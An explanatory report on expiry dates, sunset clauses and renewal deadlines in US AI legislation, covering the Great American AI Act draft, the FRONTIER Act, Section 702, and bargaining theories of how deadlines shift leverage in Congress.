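# Expiry Dates and Renewal Deadlines in AI Legislation

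## What it means for a law to expire

Most laws stay in force until a legislature repeals them. Some contain a sunset clause, a provision that ends the law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature acts. The legislature can renew such a law by passing a reauthorization, a new law that extends the expiring authority, or restores it if the date has passed. A lapse is a period in which the authority has expired and the legislature has not renewed it.

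People disagree about whether laws on artificial intelligence should expire unless renewed, and whether the public bodies that test AI models, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), should need renewal every few years. The Great American AI Act, a draft by US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would end most of its safety provisions and its override of state AI laws after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Supporters of expiry dates say they force legislators to revisit rules that changes in the technology may have made outdated. Critics expect a few legislators to withhold a renewal that most of their colleagues want in order to win something else, and they expect gaps in oversight whenever the bargaining fails.

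### Five kinds of deadline

Legislators attach dates to laws in several ways that are easy to confuse. Readers can tell them apart by the default outcome, which is what happens if the legislature passes nothing by the date.

| Kind of date | Default outcome if the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|
| Expiry of a legal power | The government can no longer use the power |
| Expiry of permission to fund | The programme stays lawful, and Congress can still pay for it |
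| End of annual funding | The money stops, but the legal duties remain |
| Review clause | An evaluation falls due, and the law stays in force |
| Start date | A new rule takes effect |

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a legal power with an end date. It lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each target, under procedures that a special court approves for up to a year at a time. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an automatic repeal date and has set a new date at every renewal, according to *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), a paper by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. If Section 702 expires, a transition clause keeps court orders already in effect in force until their own end dates. Its forerunner, a temporary law with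 a life of 180 days, expired in February 2008, and Congress did not enact the replacement until July.

The expiry of a power does not always reduce regulation. When federal preemption expires, federal law no longer displaces state law, and the states regain their authority.

Permission to fund a programme can expire while the authority to run it continues. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that Congress splits its spending decisions in two. An authorization sets up an agency or programme and defines what it may do, and an appropriation supplies the money. Many authorizations also include a separate "authorization of appropriations", which covers how much Congress may later spend and in which years. If that line expires, any member of the House can object to new money for the programme through a point of order, a formal complaint that a bill breaks the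 chamber's rules. But these rules only govern how Congress considers a bill, and Congress can waive them. If it enacts the money anyway, the appropriation "carries its own authorization", in the words of the government's auditors.

Congress often funds programmes whose authorizations of appropriations have expired. In *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office counted 1,447 such authorizations that had expired before fiscal year 2026 began, and tied 512 of them to $494 billion in 2026 appropriations. It found no 2026 appropriations for the other 935, though it warns that it may have missed some. A programme may therefore keep its funding after its authorization of appropriations expires, but this is not guaranteed. Anyone who reads that an AI programme's "authorization expires in 2029" needs to find out which kind of authorization it is.

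By contrast, annual funding can run out while the law stays in force. Saturno notes that an agency's statutory duties continue even if Congress provides too little money to carry them out, and that the agency generally cannot move money from its other accounts. An AI testing institute with a permanent founding statute would therefore still have to stop much of its work if its annual funding lapsed.

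The last two kinds do not end a law. A review clause requires someone to evaluate a law by a set date, but the law stays in force even if the evaluation is late or poor. A start date brings a new rule into effect unless legislators act, so the rule's opponents need new legislation to stop or delay it. Congress sometimes passes such legislation, and the Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* describes temporary provisions that delay a regulation, so that its duties begin when the delay expires, or impose a moratorium on some activity.

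### How a renewal gets through Congress

The renewal of Section 702 in 2023 and 2024 is a useful example because it ran into trouble at nearly every stage where a renewal can fail.

A renewal normally starts in the committee responsible for the subject. The chair decides whether the committee takes up the bill, and a majority of its members can rewrite it or vote it down. In late 2023 two House committees, Judiciary and Intelligence, approved rival renewal bills, which differed over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans. The Speaker, who controls what reaches the House floor, dropped his plan to hold votes on them. With the authority about to expire, Congress extended it to April 2024 in that December's defence law (Lauenroth, 2025, *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*). A stopgap extension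 like this one renews a law for weeks or months, postponing the deadline without settling the dispute.

House leaders bring most major bills to the floor under a special rule, a resolution from the Rules Committee that sets the terms of debate. The House must adopt the rule by simple majority before it can debate the bill. Members of the minority party usually vote against the rule whatever they think of the bill, so a small group in the majority party can defeat it. Nineteen Republicans did this in April 2024 to a bill that would have lasted five years. The bill came back with a two-year term and passed. Leaders can get around such a group by suspending the rules, but that takes a two-thirds vote and therefore many votes from the other party.

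In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can hold up a renewal. A single senator can also delay a vote by several days by refusing to agree to a quick schedule, which matters most when a deadline is close. Senators who wanted amendments to the Section 702 bill held out for votes on them until the final evening, and Congress finished the renewal in the early hours of the next morning, after the power had expired.

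Finally, the bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. President Biden signed this bill on 20 April 2024, with a new end date of 20 April 2026.

A renewal that cannot pass on its own can be attached to another bill. This is usually a must-pass bill, such as annual defence or funding legislation, because blocking it would do so much damage. In the final weeks of 2026, for example, Senate leaders were preparing one package that combined government funding, the defence bill, a five-year farm bill and possibly a renewal of the surveillance power, which had lapsed in June, according to Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said leaders were combining the bills because Congress had run out of time to move them one by one.

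Bundling measures into one bill lets anyone who can block the bill block everything in it. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline Republicans, opposed the combined bill and had enough votes to defeat the procedural vote, according to Political Wire's *Congress Faces Crunch Time for Government Funding* (2026). AI measures are already being added to larger bills. At one point in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The Obernolte–Trahan draft is itself a bundle, since it would also extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

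Stopgaps can follow one another for a long time. In government funding, the stopgap is a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at roughly their existing budgets. Congress passed one in 2026 that postponed the funding dispute until after the November midterm elections (Kalra, 2026, *Congress Punts Government Funding Fight Until After the Midterms*). It was due to expire on 11 December. By late November, the most likely next step was another stopgap into February or March, and the White House had already sent a list of requests to attach to it, including money for missile defence (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Without a new funding measure, funding would have lapsed for the third time that year.

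### Where the idea came from

The classic argument for expiry appears in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789. Jefferson started from the premise that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it, so a generation may bind itself but not its successors. To measure a generation, he used a French mortality table to calculate how soon half of the adults alive at a given moment would be dead. The answer was 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19. He concluded that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years".

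Jefferson thought that letting each generation repeal the laws it dislikes was a poor substitute for having laws expire. He argued that the people cannot assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way, so in practice a law with a time limit is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". The same obstacles stand in the way of renewal, much as critics of sunset clauses say today. Madison objected in his reply that unless legislators renewed every law on time, the rights that depended on those laws would vanish with them, and people would fight over whether to revive the old arrangements or remake them.

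Congress followed Madison's view for more than a century, giving most agencies permanent authority and keeping temporary authorizations for programmes that it meant to be short. That changed after the Second World War. In 1965 the federal budget director told Congress that about 95 per cent of programmes had held long-term or indefinite authorizations at the war's end, and that twenty years later nearly a third of the budget depended on yearly renewal. The first figure is a share of programmes and the second is a share of spending, so together they clearly show the direction of the shift but not its size.

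Part of the motive was rivalry inside Congress. Committees that wrote policy wanted more say over the committees that handed out money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes in the Purposes and Frequency of Authorizations of Appropriations*. They also wanted to watch new agencies closely and keep up with programmes in "rapidly changing conditions". From the 1980s on, though, Congress moved many programmes to longer schedules or let their authorizations lapse for years at a time, partly because renewals kept arriving late.

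The states used expiry dates to oversee their own agencies. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which closed regulatory agencies on a fixed schedule unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. By the early 1980s most states had adopted some version of it.

### The reasons for and against

The first argument for expiry is that legislators who regulate something new are partly guessing, and an end date commits them to review the law once they have evidence. The Congressional Research Service found that yearly renewals of federal programmes tended to bring small adjustments, while renewals every two to five years brought broader changes in policy.

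Sunset clauses also help Congress control the agencies that hold the power. Lauenroth describes a sunset clause as reversing a presumption, so that the power ends unless Congress renews it, rather than continuing unless Congress revokes it. A president will usually veto a bill that takes away a permanent power, so Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to get the power back. If the power is due to expire, an ordinary majority can let it lapse or demand changes in return for renewing it, and officials have to explain to Congress why they still need it. Congress has amended Section 702 mainly when renewing it.

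An expiry date can also make a law easier to pass. A legislator who doubts a bill may accept it for three years when she would have fought it as a permanent measure. Some critics consider this dangerous because legislators may vote for sweeping powers that they would never have granted permanently. Lauenroth replies that these critics mistake correlation for causation.

The main argument against expiry is that it gives a law's opponents the power to block it. Supporters must win at every stage from committee to signature to renew the law, so opponents can end it by winning at any one of them. Those opponents may not even dislike the law, and may hold up the renewal to get something unrelated from people who want it. A second objection is uncertainty. Companies may put off spending on compliance with a rule that could vanish in two years, and skilled staff may hesitate to join an institute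 with an end date. A third is that a crowded calendar or a miscalculation can cause a law to lapse even if nobody wants it to.

The pace of AI development strengthens the arguments both for and against expiry dates. New models arrive within months of one another, so a rule written for one generation may fit the next badly, and legislators could take years to reopen a permanent law. But the same speed makes a lapse riskier, because during a gap of even a few months developers can release systems that nobody had in mind when legislators wrote the rule.

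## Expiry dates in American AI laws and bills

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 to collect comments before introducing a bill. The 269-page draft covers job retraining, fraud, research funding and many other subjects, but most of its expiry dates apply to the parts that govern frontier models. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

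### What would end after three years

The draft would give CAISI its own statute, with a director, a long list of duties and the power to pay technical experts more than the usual government rates. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor (an "independent verification organization") licensed by CAISI. Smaller frontier developers would be exempt from both requirements, but would still have to report serious safety incidents if their revenue exceeded $50 million. States would lose the power to regulate how developers build AI models.

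All of this would last three years from enactment. In the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a one-sentence sunset clause would end the whole section on CAISI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the same term for the transparency duties, the audits and the preemption of state law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found another three-year limit on provisions that would offer grants to the people who maintain widely used open-source software and require large developers to give them access to AI models for security work.

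| Part of the June 2026 draft | End date | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's statute | Three years after enactment | CAISI loses its statutory duties and powers |
| Risk plans, transparency reports and incident reports | Three years after enactment | The federal duties end |
| Outside audits | Three years after enactment | Developers no longer need a licensed auditor |
| Preemption of state laws on model development | Three years after enactment | States regain their authority |
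| Help for open-source maintainers | Three years after enactment | The grants and the access requirement end |
| Authorization of appropriations for CAISI | End of fiscal year 2029 | Congress can still provide money |
| Cybersecurity information-sharing law | End of fiscal year 2035 | That law expires |
| Whistleblower protection and AI fraud penalties | None reported | They stay in force |

The published analyses mention no end date for the whistleblower section, but expiry dates on other provisions would still weaken it. According to DLA Piper, the section protects workers who report violations of any federal law or regulation on the development, deployment or operation of AI. Once the transparency and audit duties expired, failing to meet them would no longer violate federal law, so workers would have fewer violations to report.

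The draft's official summary, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, gives the end date for preemption but omits those for the provisions on CAISI, transparency and audits. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that Congress was trading a temporary override of state law for a permanent safety regime.

The three years would also start before most of the duties took effect. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish the centre and another three months to appoint its director. Large developers would have a year to publish their first risk plans, and Cato expects audits to begin after a year too. The main duties would therefore bind companies for about two years.

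The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million. If the president signed the bill in early 2027, this authorization would expire in September 2029 and the statute itself in early 2030. Between those dates, CAISI would keep its legal duties, but its funding would be open to a point of order in the House.

The cybersecurity law's authorities were due to expire at the end of September 2026. The draft would have renewed them for nine years, giving companies that share information about cyber threats a term three times as long as the one it offered the body that tests AI models.

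### What a lapse would leave in place

If Congress let all these provisions expire, some state rules for frontier developers would probably apply again. The federal duties are based heavily on frontier-model laws in California and New York and on a similar measure in Illinois, and DLA Piper concluded that the draft could preempt all three. Preemption stops a state from enforcing its law but does not repeal it, so the states could resume enforcement the day after the deadline unless they had repealed their laws in the meantime.

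Developers would then face several state regimes instead of one federal regime. These regimes would not fully overlap, since only the Illinois measure requires third-party audits. States that had held off legislating because of the federal law would have no laws ready.

CAISI could probably continue in a reduced form, because it already operates without a statute. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Commerce Department could return to that arrangement if Congress kept funding it. But the centre would lose its power to license auditors, charge fees and use the special hiring rules. It might also need a new host organization, because the draft would move it out of the standards institute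 and give it what LawAI, a legal research organization, calls a "quasi-regulatory role".

The section that establishes CAISI also exempts information that companies share with it from public-records requests, and forbids federal and state authorities to use that information to regulate the company that shared it. The section has no transition clause, so both protections would end along with the centre's duties. Existing exemptions for trade secrets would still cover some of the information, but nothing in the section would stop a regulator from using the rest.

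Companies would remain liable for violations committed before the law expired. A general federal statute preserves penalties incurred under a temporary law before its expiry, unless that law provides otherwise. The draft allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per day of violation, so a developer that stopped complying a few months before the deadline could still face a large fine afterward.

The sections also depend on one another. CAISI's director licenses the auditors, receives their findings and collects the incident reports. If Congress renewed the audit section without CAISI's statute, developers would be legally required to hire licensed auditors, but there would be no official to license them. Congress would therefore need to redraft the law carefully to renew only part of it, probably close to a deadline.

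### Why the sponsors chose an end date

In the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, her staff argue that the end date on preemption forces Congress "to remain engaged on this issue" and to look again at court rulings and changes in the technology. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, also praised the end date for keeping Congress engaged.

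One good reason to give preemption an end date is that, under a permanent override, Congress could neglect a whole subject for decades while no state could step in. With an end date, the companies that benefit from a single national rule have to argue for it again, and Congress can ask what the federal rules have achieved in exchange for displacing state law.

The reason is weaker for CAISI, and Trahan's staff did not offer it there. Each year, Congress would already decide the centre's funding and receive a report on its budget, its staffing gaps and the new dangers it saw in AI models. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who also backed the draft, was already seeking more money for CAISI in the 2027 spending bills. Congress could regularly examine the centre's work without an expiry date, although an expiry date would add the threat of the centre losing its legal powers.

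The end date probably also had a political purpose, since it could make the override easier to accept. Roll Call reported that Trahan had already met significant resistance to a three-year preemption before the draft came out. The House Democratic Commission on AI still announced its opposition within hours of the release.

### Cato's objection

Cato objects that the draft would create a large governance system and schedule most of it to expire. Officials would have to write licensing rules, auditors would have to qualify, and developers would have to set up compliance teams, all for provisions that would "unwind over a relatively short period". Cato warns that renewal would depend on "the whims of volatile political winds".

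Cato, a libertarian organization, has reservations about ending a regulation automatically because of what the government does when it has no settled law to apply. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic, an AI developer, announced that the government had used export controls to suspend access to two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the order so complex that it cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Cato saw this as improvised regulation based on an obscure and debatable evaluation, and hoped that published duties and independent audits would be more predictable for companies.

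If that is right, expiry would return developers to export-control orders and whatever else a worried administration could find, rather than to a free market. The American Action Forum similarly observes that, before the draft, federal AI policy rested mostly on executive orders and agency guidance that could change after each election. A three-year statute would only partly reduce that problem, because one signed in 2027 would come up for renewal in 2030, under the president elected in 2028.

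Cato's objection depends on renewal failing, or at least on people doubting it enough to hold back. Congress repeatedly renews many temporary laws. But Cato can make its point about planning without predicting a lapse, because an auditor deciding whether to enter the market in the second year would have to judge the odds of renewal.

### The FRONTIER Act dropped the end dates

Obernolte, Trahan and the four other backers of the draft introduced a narrower bill on 23 July 2026, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as turning one part of the June draft into legislation. The bill's text, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no sunset clause, so its transparency duties, audits and preemption would continue until Congress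 repealed them.

The sponsors do not explain the change in their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). In it, Trahan spoke of giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on", which is easier to promise without an end date. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said comments on the first draft from researchers, experts and civil society groups had led to a better bill.

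A state legislator might reasonably prefer either version of preemption, depending on whether she cared more about the breadth of the override or about getting the power back. The June draft would have overridden any state law that specifically regulated model development, but only for three years. The FRONTIER Act would override state duties in three areas, with no time limit: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits that deal with such risk, and the reporting of safety incidents. Trahan's staff listed California's law on summaries of training data among those the June draft would preempt, but that law appears to fall outside the FRONTIER Act because its purpose is not to manage catastrophic risk.

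The bill leaves out CAISI. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, license the auditors and receive the incident reports. Lawmakers pursued a separate statute for the centre. In June the House Science Committee's (2026) substitute text for another bill, H.R. 9363, proposed a "Center for AI Security and Innovation". Splitting the work between bills would at least keep a fight over one part from automatically endangering the others.

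#### Orders that expire under a law that does not

The FRONTIER Act puts expiry dates on emergency orders. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, starting with a provisional order that would lapse after 45 days at the latest. Within ten days of receiving the order, the developer could ask for a hearing. The secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

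To keep the restriction going, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings before the provisional order lapsed. A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

This design keeps what is useful about a sunset clause. The default favours the developer, so the government has to keep justifying its intervention. But if the danger persists, one official can renew an order quickly, without a new act of Congress. If a renewal fails, only that restriction on one developer ends, and the rest of the oversight system stays in place.

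#### Reviews in place of a deadline

The bill relies on regular reviews for its permanent rules. The under secretary would review the minimum standards for developers' risk plans every year. Congress would receive annual reports on safety incidents, starting in 2028. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report each year on whether the market for outside auditors was working and whether those auditors were independent of the AI industry.

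At least every two years, the under secretary would also review the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This is a weakness because "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which the bill mentions, could let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, and only Congress could bring those models within the law. The June draft would have required Congress to revisit the definitions in the third year or lose the whole regime, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let Congress leave them alone indefinitely.

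The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. As of September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action. The White House was also an obstacle because it had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

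### Earlier proposals with time limits

The three-year preemption followed two proposals for longer ones. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. In late June two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, agreed to cut the term to five years and exempt more kinds of state law. Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

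Halving the term had not satisfied opponents, who objected to having no rules for any length of time. The June 2026 draft shortened the term again and, more importantly, proposed federal duties for the period when states could not act. State regulation returns when such a bar expires, so the companies that prefer a national standard bear the risk of a missed renewal.

Cruz tried a different approach in September 2025 with the SANDBOX Act. The bill would let a company ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal regulations that stood in the way of an AI product. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could seek renewals up to a total of ten years. Each company's waiver would expire separately, much as each emergency order does under the FRONTIER Act. If a waiver lapsed, the ordinary regulation would apply to that company again.

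The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed in the Senate the same month, shows why it matters which provision expires. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without meeting the programme's requirements, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

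If a future Congress let such a programme expire but left the prohibition in force, developers could not lawfully release a new system, because no office would remain to evaluate it. If the prohibition expired too, they could release any system without evaluation. A drafting mistake about which provisions expire could therefore turn a missed deadline into a ban on new systems.

### End dates in enacted AI laws

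Congress has already put end dates in several AI statutes. These statutes mostly limit the government's own activities, so a missed renewal would do less damage than one under the June draft.

| Law | What ends | End date |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | The federal initiative that coordinates AI research | January 2031 |
| AI in Government Act of 2020 | The section that created an AI centre to advise agencies | December 2025 |
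| Advancing American AI Act (2022) | The duty of agencies to keep lists of their AI uses | Early 2028 |
| Utah's AI Policy Act (2024) | The state AI policy office and its regulatory relief programme | May 2025, later moved to July 2027 |

The National AI Initiative Act limits its initiative to ten years from 1 January 2021. The June draft would have added CAISI's statute to this act, which would then have contained both the ten-year limit and a separate three-year limit that began later.

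The AI in Government Act has the same complication on a smaller scale. Its five-year limit covers the section that set up an AI Center of Excellence in the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing, but not the sections that call for guidance on agencies' use of AI.

The Advancing American AI Act requires agencies, for five years, to keep inventories of how they use AI. These inventories help outsiders find out, for example, whether an agency uses AI to decide on benefits. When the requirement ends, the White House could continue the inventories through its own guidance or drop them. If it dropped them, Congress would need to pass a new law to bring them back.

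Utah is the clearest case of a legislature moving an expiry date. Its AI act took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to be repealed exactly a year later. Because the state legislature holds its regular session in the first weeks of each year, legislators had one session to decide the future of an office that had existed for less than a year. They had little experience on which to judge the act, and in 2025 they postponed the repeal to 1 July 2027.

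### The Defense Production Act

The federal government's first mandatory reporting requirement for AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry for national defence. Most of the act's powers, including the power to demand information from companies, expire unless Congress renews them. A 2018 renewal extended them to 30 September 2025.

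President Biden used that power in an executive order of October 2023 to require developers using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made these reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the department finished the regulation.

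The reporting requirement ended eight months before the Defense Production Act, the statute it relied on, was due to expire. It was vulnerable because one president had created it by order and the next could cancel it the same way, even if Congress had made the Act permanent.

A president could restore the reporting on the same basis only if the power to demand information had not expired. To renew that power, Congress would have to renew a law that is mainly about military supplies, and members may vote on it for reasons unrelated to AI. The FRONTIER Act would avoid both problems by putting its incident-reporting duty in a separate, permanent statute.

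## How an expiry date shifts bargaining power

An expiry date changes what each side gets if negotiations fail, so it changes what each side will accept to avoid failure. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works out the basic logic for communities that vote on public spending. In its agenda-setter model, one party, the setter, writes a proposal that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, they get the default outcome.

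A voter accepts any proposal she likes at least as much as the default. The setter, whom Romer and Rosenthal assume is an official who wants the largest possible budget, therefore proposes the largest one a majority will accept. The worse the default is for voters, the larger the budget the setter can get.

Their example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is sound, voters will approve only a modest replacement, but if it is falling down, they will approve an expensive one because voting no would leave them with the old bridge. If the old bridge is in bad enough condition, the department can win approval for a replacement so costly that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

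In 1976 senators were considering a sunset bill that would have made Congress reauthorize federal programmes at least every five years, to cut waste. Romer and Rosenthal warned that it could have the opposite effect. If most members were unwilling to let a programme end, the agency that ran it could use the threat of a zero budget to win a bigger one. For important programmes, they thought, a default budget above zero would control spending better. They acknowledged that this argument went beyond their formal results, and it assumes that agencies in effect write their own budget proposals.

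### Audits on a scale from 0 to 10

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strict a law's audit requirements are for AI developers. Supporters of regulation want 8, sceptics want 4, and the current law is at 6. Both sides have to agree to any new law, and each side's loss is the distance between the law and the number it wants.

If the law is permanent, it stays at 6. Supporters would like to raise it, but sceptics refuse because any increase takes it further from 4. Supporters refuse any reduction because it takes the law further from the higher level they want.

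Now suppose the law expires, and audits fall to 0 unless Congress renews it. If supporters write the renewal, they can get 8. Sceptics' ideal is 4, which is as far from 0 as from 8, so they will accept anything up to 8. At exactly 8 they are indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. Supporters who doubted this could offer 7.9. If sceptics write the renewal, they can get 4. Supporters dislike 4, but they will accept it because it is closer than 0 to their ideal of 8.

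In general, a side that wants *b* and faces a default of *d* will accept any level *x* for which |*x* − *b*| ≤ |*d* − *b*|. The side that writes the bill picks the acceptable level closest to its own ideal. This gives different results for different defaults:

| What happens without a new law | If supporters write the bill | If sceptics write the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Audits stay at 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Audits fall to 0 | 8 | 4 |
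| Audits fall to 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Audits rise to 10 | 8 | 6 |

The same sunset clause can therefore strengthen or weaken the law, depending on who writes the renewal. The outcome also depends on the default. If some audits survive expiry (level 2), sceptics have less to fear from a lapse, and supporters can no longer use the deadline to push the law above 6. The default in the last row resembles the accidental ban that a drafting mistake could produce under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A default that strict would hurt sceptics so much that the law could not end up below 6.

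The deadline gives supporters leverage only if sceptics would dislike a lapse. Sceptics who wanted 1 audit instead of 4 would accept no more than 2, and sceptics who wanted no audits would wait for the law to expire. Before agreeing to a sunset clause, supporters of an AI law should ask whether its opponents want a milder law or no law.

In Congress, it is often unclear who "writes the bill". Committee chairs and party leaders usually do, but the nineteen Republicans who blocked the surveillance renewal in April 2024 got its term cut from five years to two without drafting the bill. A group has some of the bill writer's power if it can credibly threaten to reject every version but its own.

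### Charging for a renewal

So far the two sides have bargained only over audits. A group that can block a renewal most legislators want can also withhold it to win something else, such as a tax break or a judge's confirmation, a tactic called hostage-taking.

The example implies a limit on what sceptics can demand in return for renewal. Supporters lose 8 if the law lapses and 2 if Congress renews it at 6, so renewal leaves them 6 better off than a lapse. Sceptics can demand unrelated concessions that leave supporters up to 6 worse off before supporters would prefer the lapse. If sceptics also insist on weakening the law to 4, renewal leaves supporters only 4 better off, and the limit falls to 4. Under a permanent law the limit is zero, because supporters keep the law at 6 by doing nothing.

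Carrying out this threat would hurt the sceptics, who want some audits and would lose 4 if the law lapsed. A faction with no opinion about audits would lose nothing, so it can hold out more easily than the law's actual opponents.

Side disputes can derail a bill even if nearly everyone wants something to pass. After the attacks of September 2001, the companies that insure insurers stopped covering terrorism, and many commercial policies were due to expire at the end of that year. According to *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), Congress broadly agreed that the federal government should respond. But the Senate adjourned without passing a bill, largely because of a dispute over limits on lawsuits, and Congress did not finish the law until November 2002. The delay was expensive for property owners. One Georgia county paid more for its terrorism policy than it had paid for all its property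 insurance the year before.

### Who concedes first

If both sides would lose from a lapse, each may let the deadline approach in the hope that the other will concede first. This tactic is called brinkmanship. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Thinking about nuclear war, he asked how anyone could use a threat that would ruin both sides if carried out. Nobody would believe a threat to jump off a cliff while tied to an opponent, but one of the pair could walk down a steepening slope where either might slip and pull the other over. The threat is then a risk of disaster that neither side fully controls, and the side less willing to bear it gives way.

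A law with an expiry date lapses at a fixed moment, but nobody knows exactly when it becomes too late for Congress to act. In 2024, for example, Congress renewed the Section 702 surveillance power slightly after it was due to expire. Delaying a renewal therefore resembles Thomas Schelling's account of brinkmanship, in which the parties stand on a slope and the risk of slipping grows as they move further down.

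The audit example shows how much risk of a lapse each side would accept. Suppose supporters are holding out for 6 and sceptics for 4. Let *p* be the chance that holding out causes a lapse, and assume that the other side concedes if there is no lapse. Supporters expect to lose 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) by holding out and 4 by conceding, so they hold out while *p* is below one third. Sceptics expect to lose 4*p* by holding out and 2 by conceding, so they hold out until *p* reaches one half. If the risk climbs steadily as the date approaches, supporters give way first because they would lose more from a lapse.

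Schelling also argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to retreat. A legislator who promises on television never to vote for a renewal without her amendment makes it harder for herself to back down, and colleagues who believe her may accept the amendment. If legislators on both sides make such promises, the law lapses.

#### Agreements at the last moment

Bargainers settle late even in a laboratory, where no one has a reputation or a constituency to protect. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker had pairs of anonymous subjects negotiate by computer over how to divide 100 lottery tickets, each worth a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize. If time ran out before they agreed, neither could win anything. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds. Varying conditions such as the size of the prizes or what the players knew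 about each other affected the terms of the deals much more than their timing.

Lawyers behave in a similar way. Williams found in 1983 that the parties in one sample of court cases settled 70 per cent of them in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 per cent on the day of the trial.

A renewal that passes at the last minute is weak evidence of bad faith or unusual hostility. People negotiating against a deadline tend to use all the time they have, because conceding early gives up something they might have kept by waiting. But waiting that long means a small accident in the final hours can cause the law to lapse.

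Shortening the time for talks may make this worse. In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019) gave pairs different amounts of time to reach a deal. Opening offers, concessions and settlements were much the same, but pairs under more time pressure failed to agree more often, especially when their opening offers were far apart. Unlike these pairs, Congress can start work on a renewal years ahead. If it waits until the last weeks, the experiment suggests that members will make the same demands and fail to agree more often.

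### Theories of temporary law

Gersen argues that an expiry date moves the fight over a law to its final year. If a law will expire after three years, its opponents have little reason to spend effort repealing it in its second year. Supporters face less opposition until the deadline, but then they have to win a new vote to keep the law, whereas without an expiry date they would only have to block a repeal.

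Gersen also argues that the majority that passes a law with an expiry date gains some control over a later Congress's agenda, because committee chairs have to deal with whatever is about to expire. In 1992, expiring laws significantly constrained about 56 per cent of committee chairs. In exchange, the majority gives its successors an easy chance to rewrite the terms. This is a bad trade if majorities change often, since the people who write the renewal may want something quite different.

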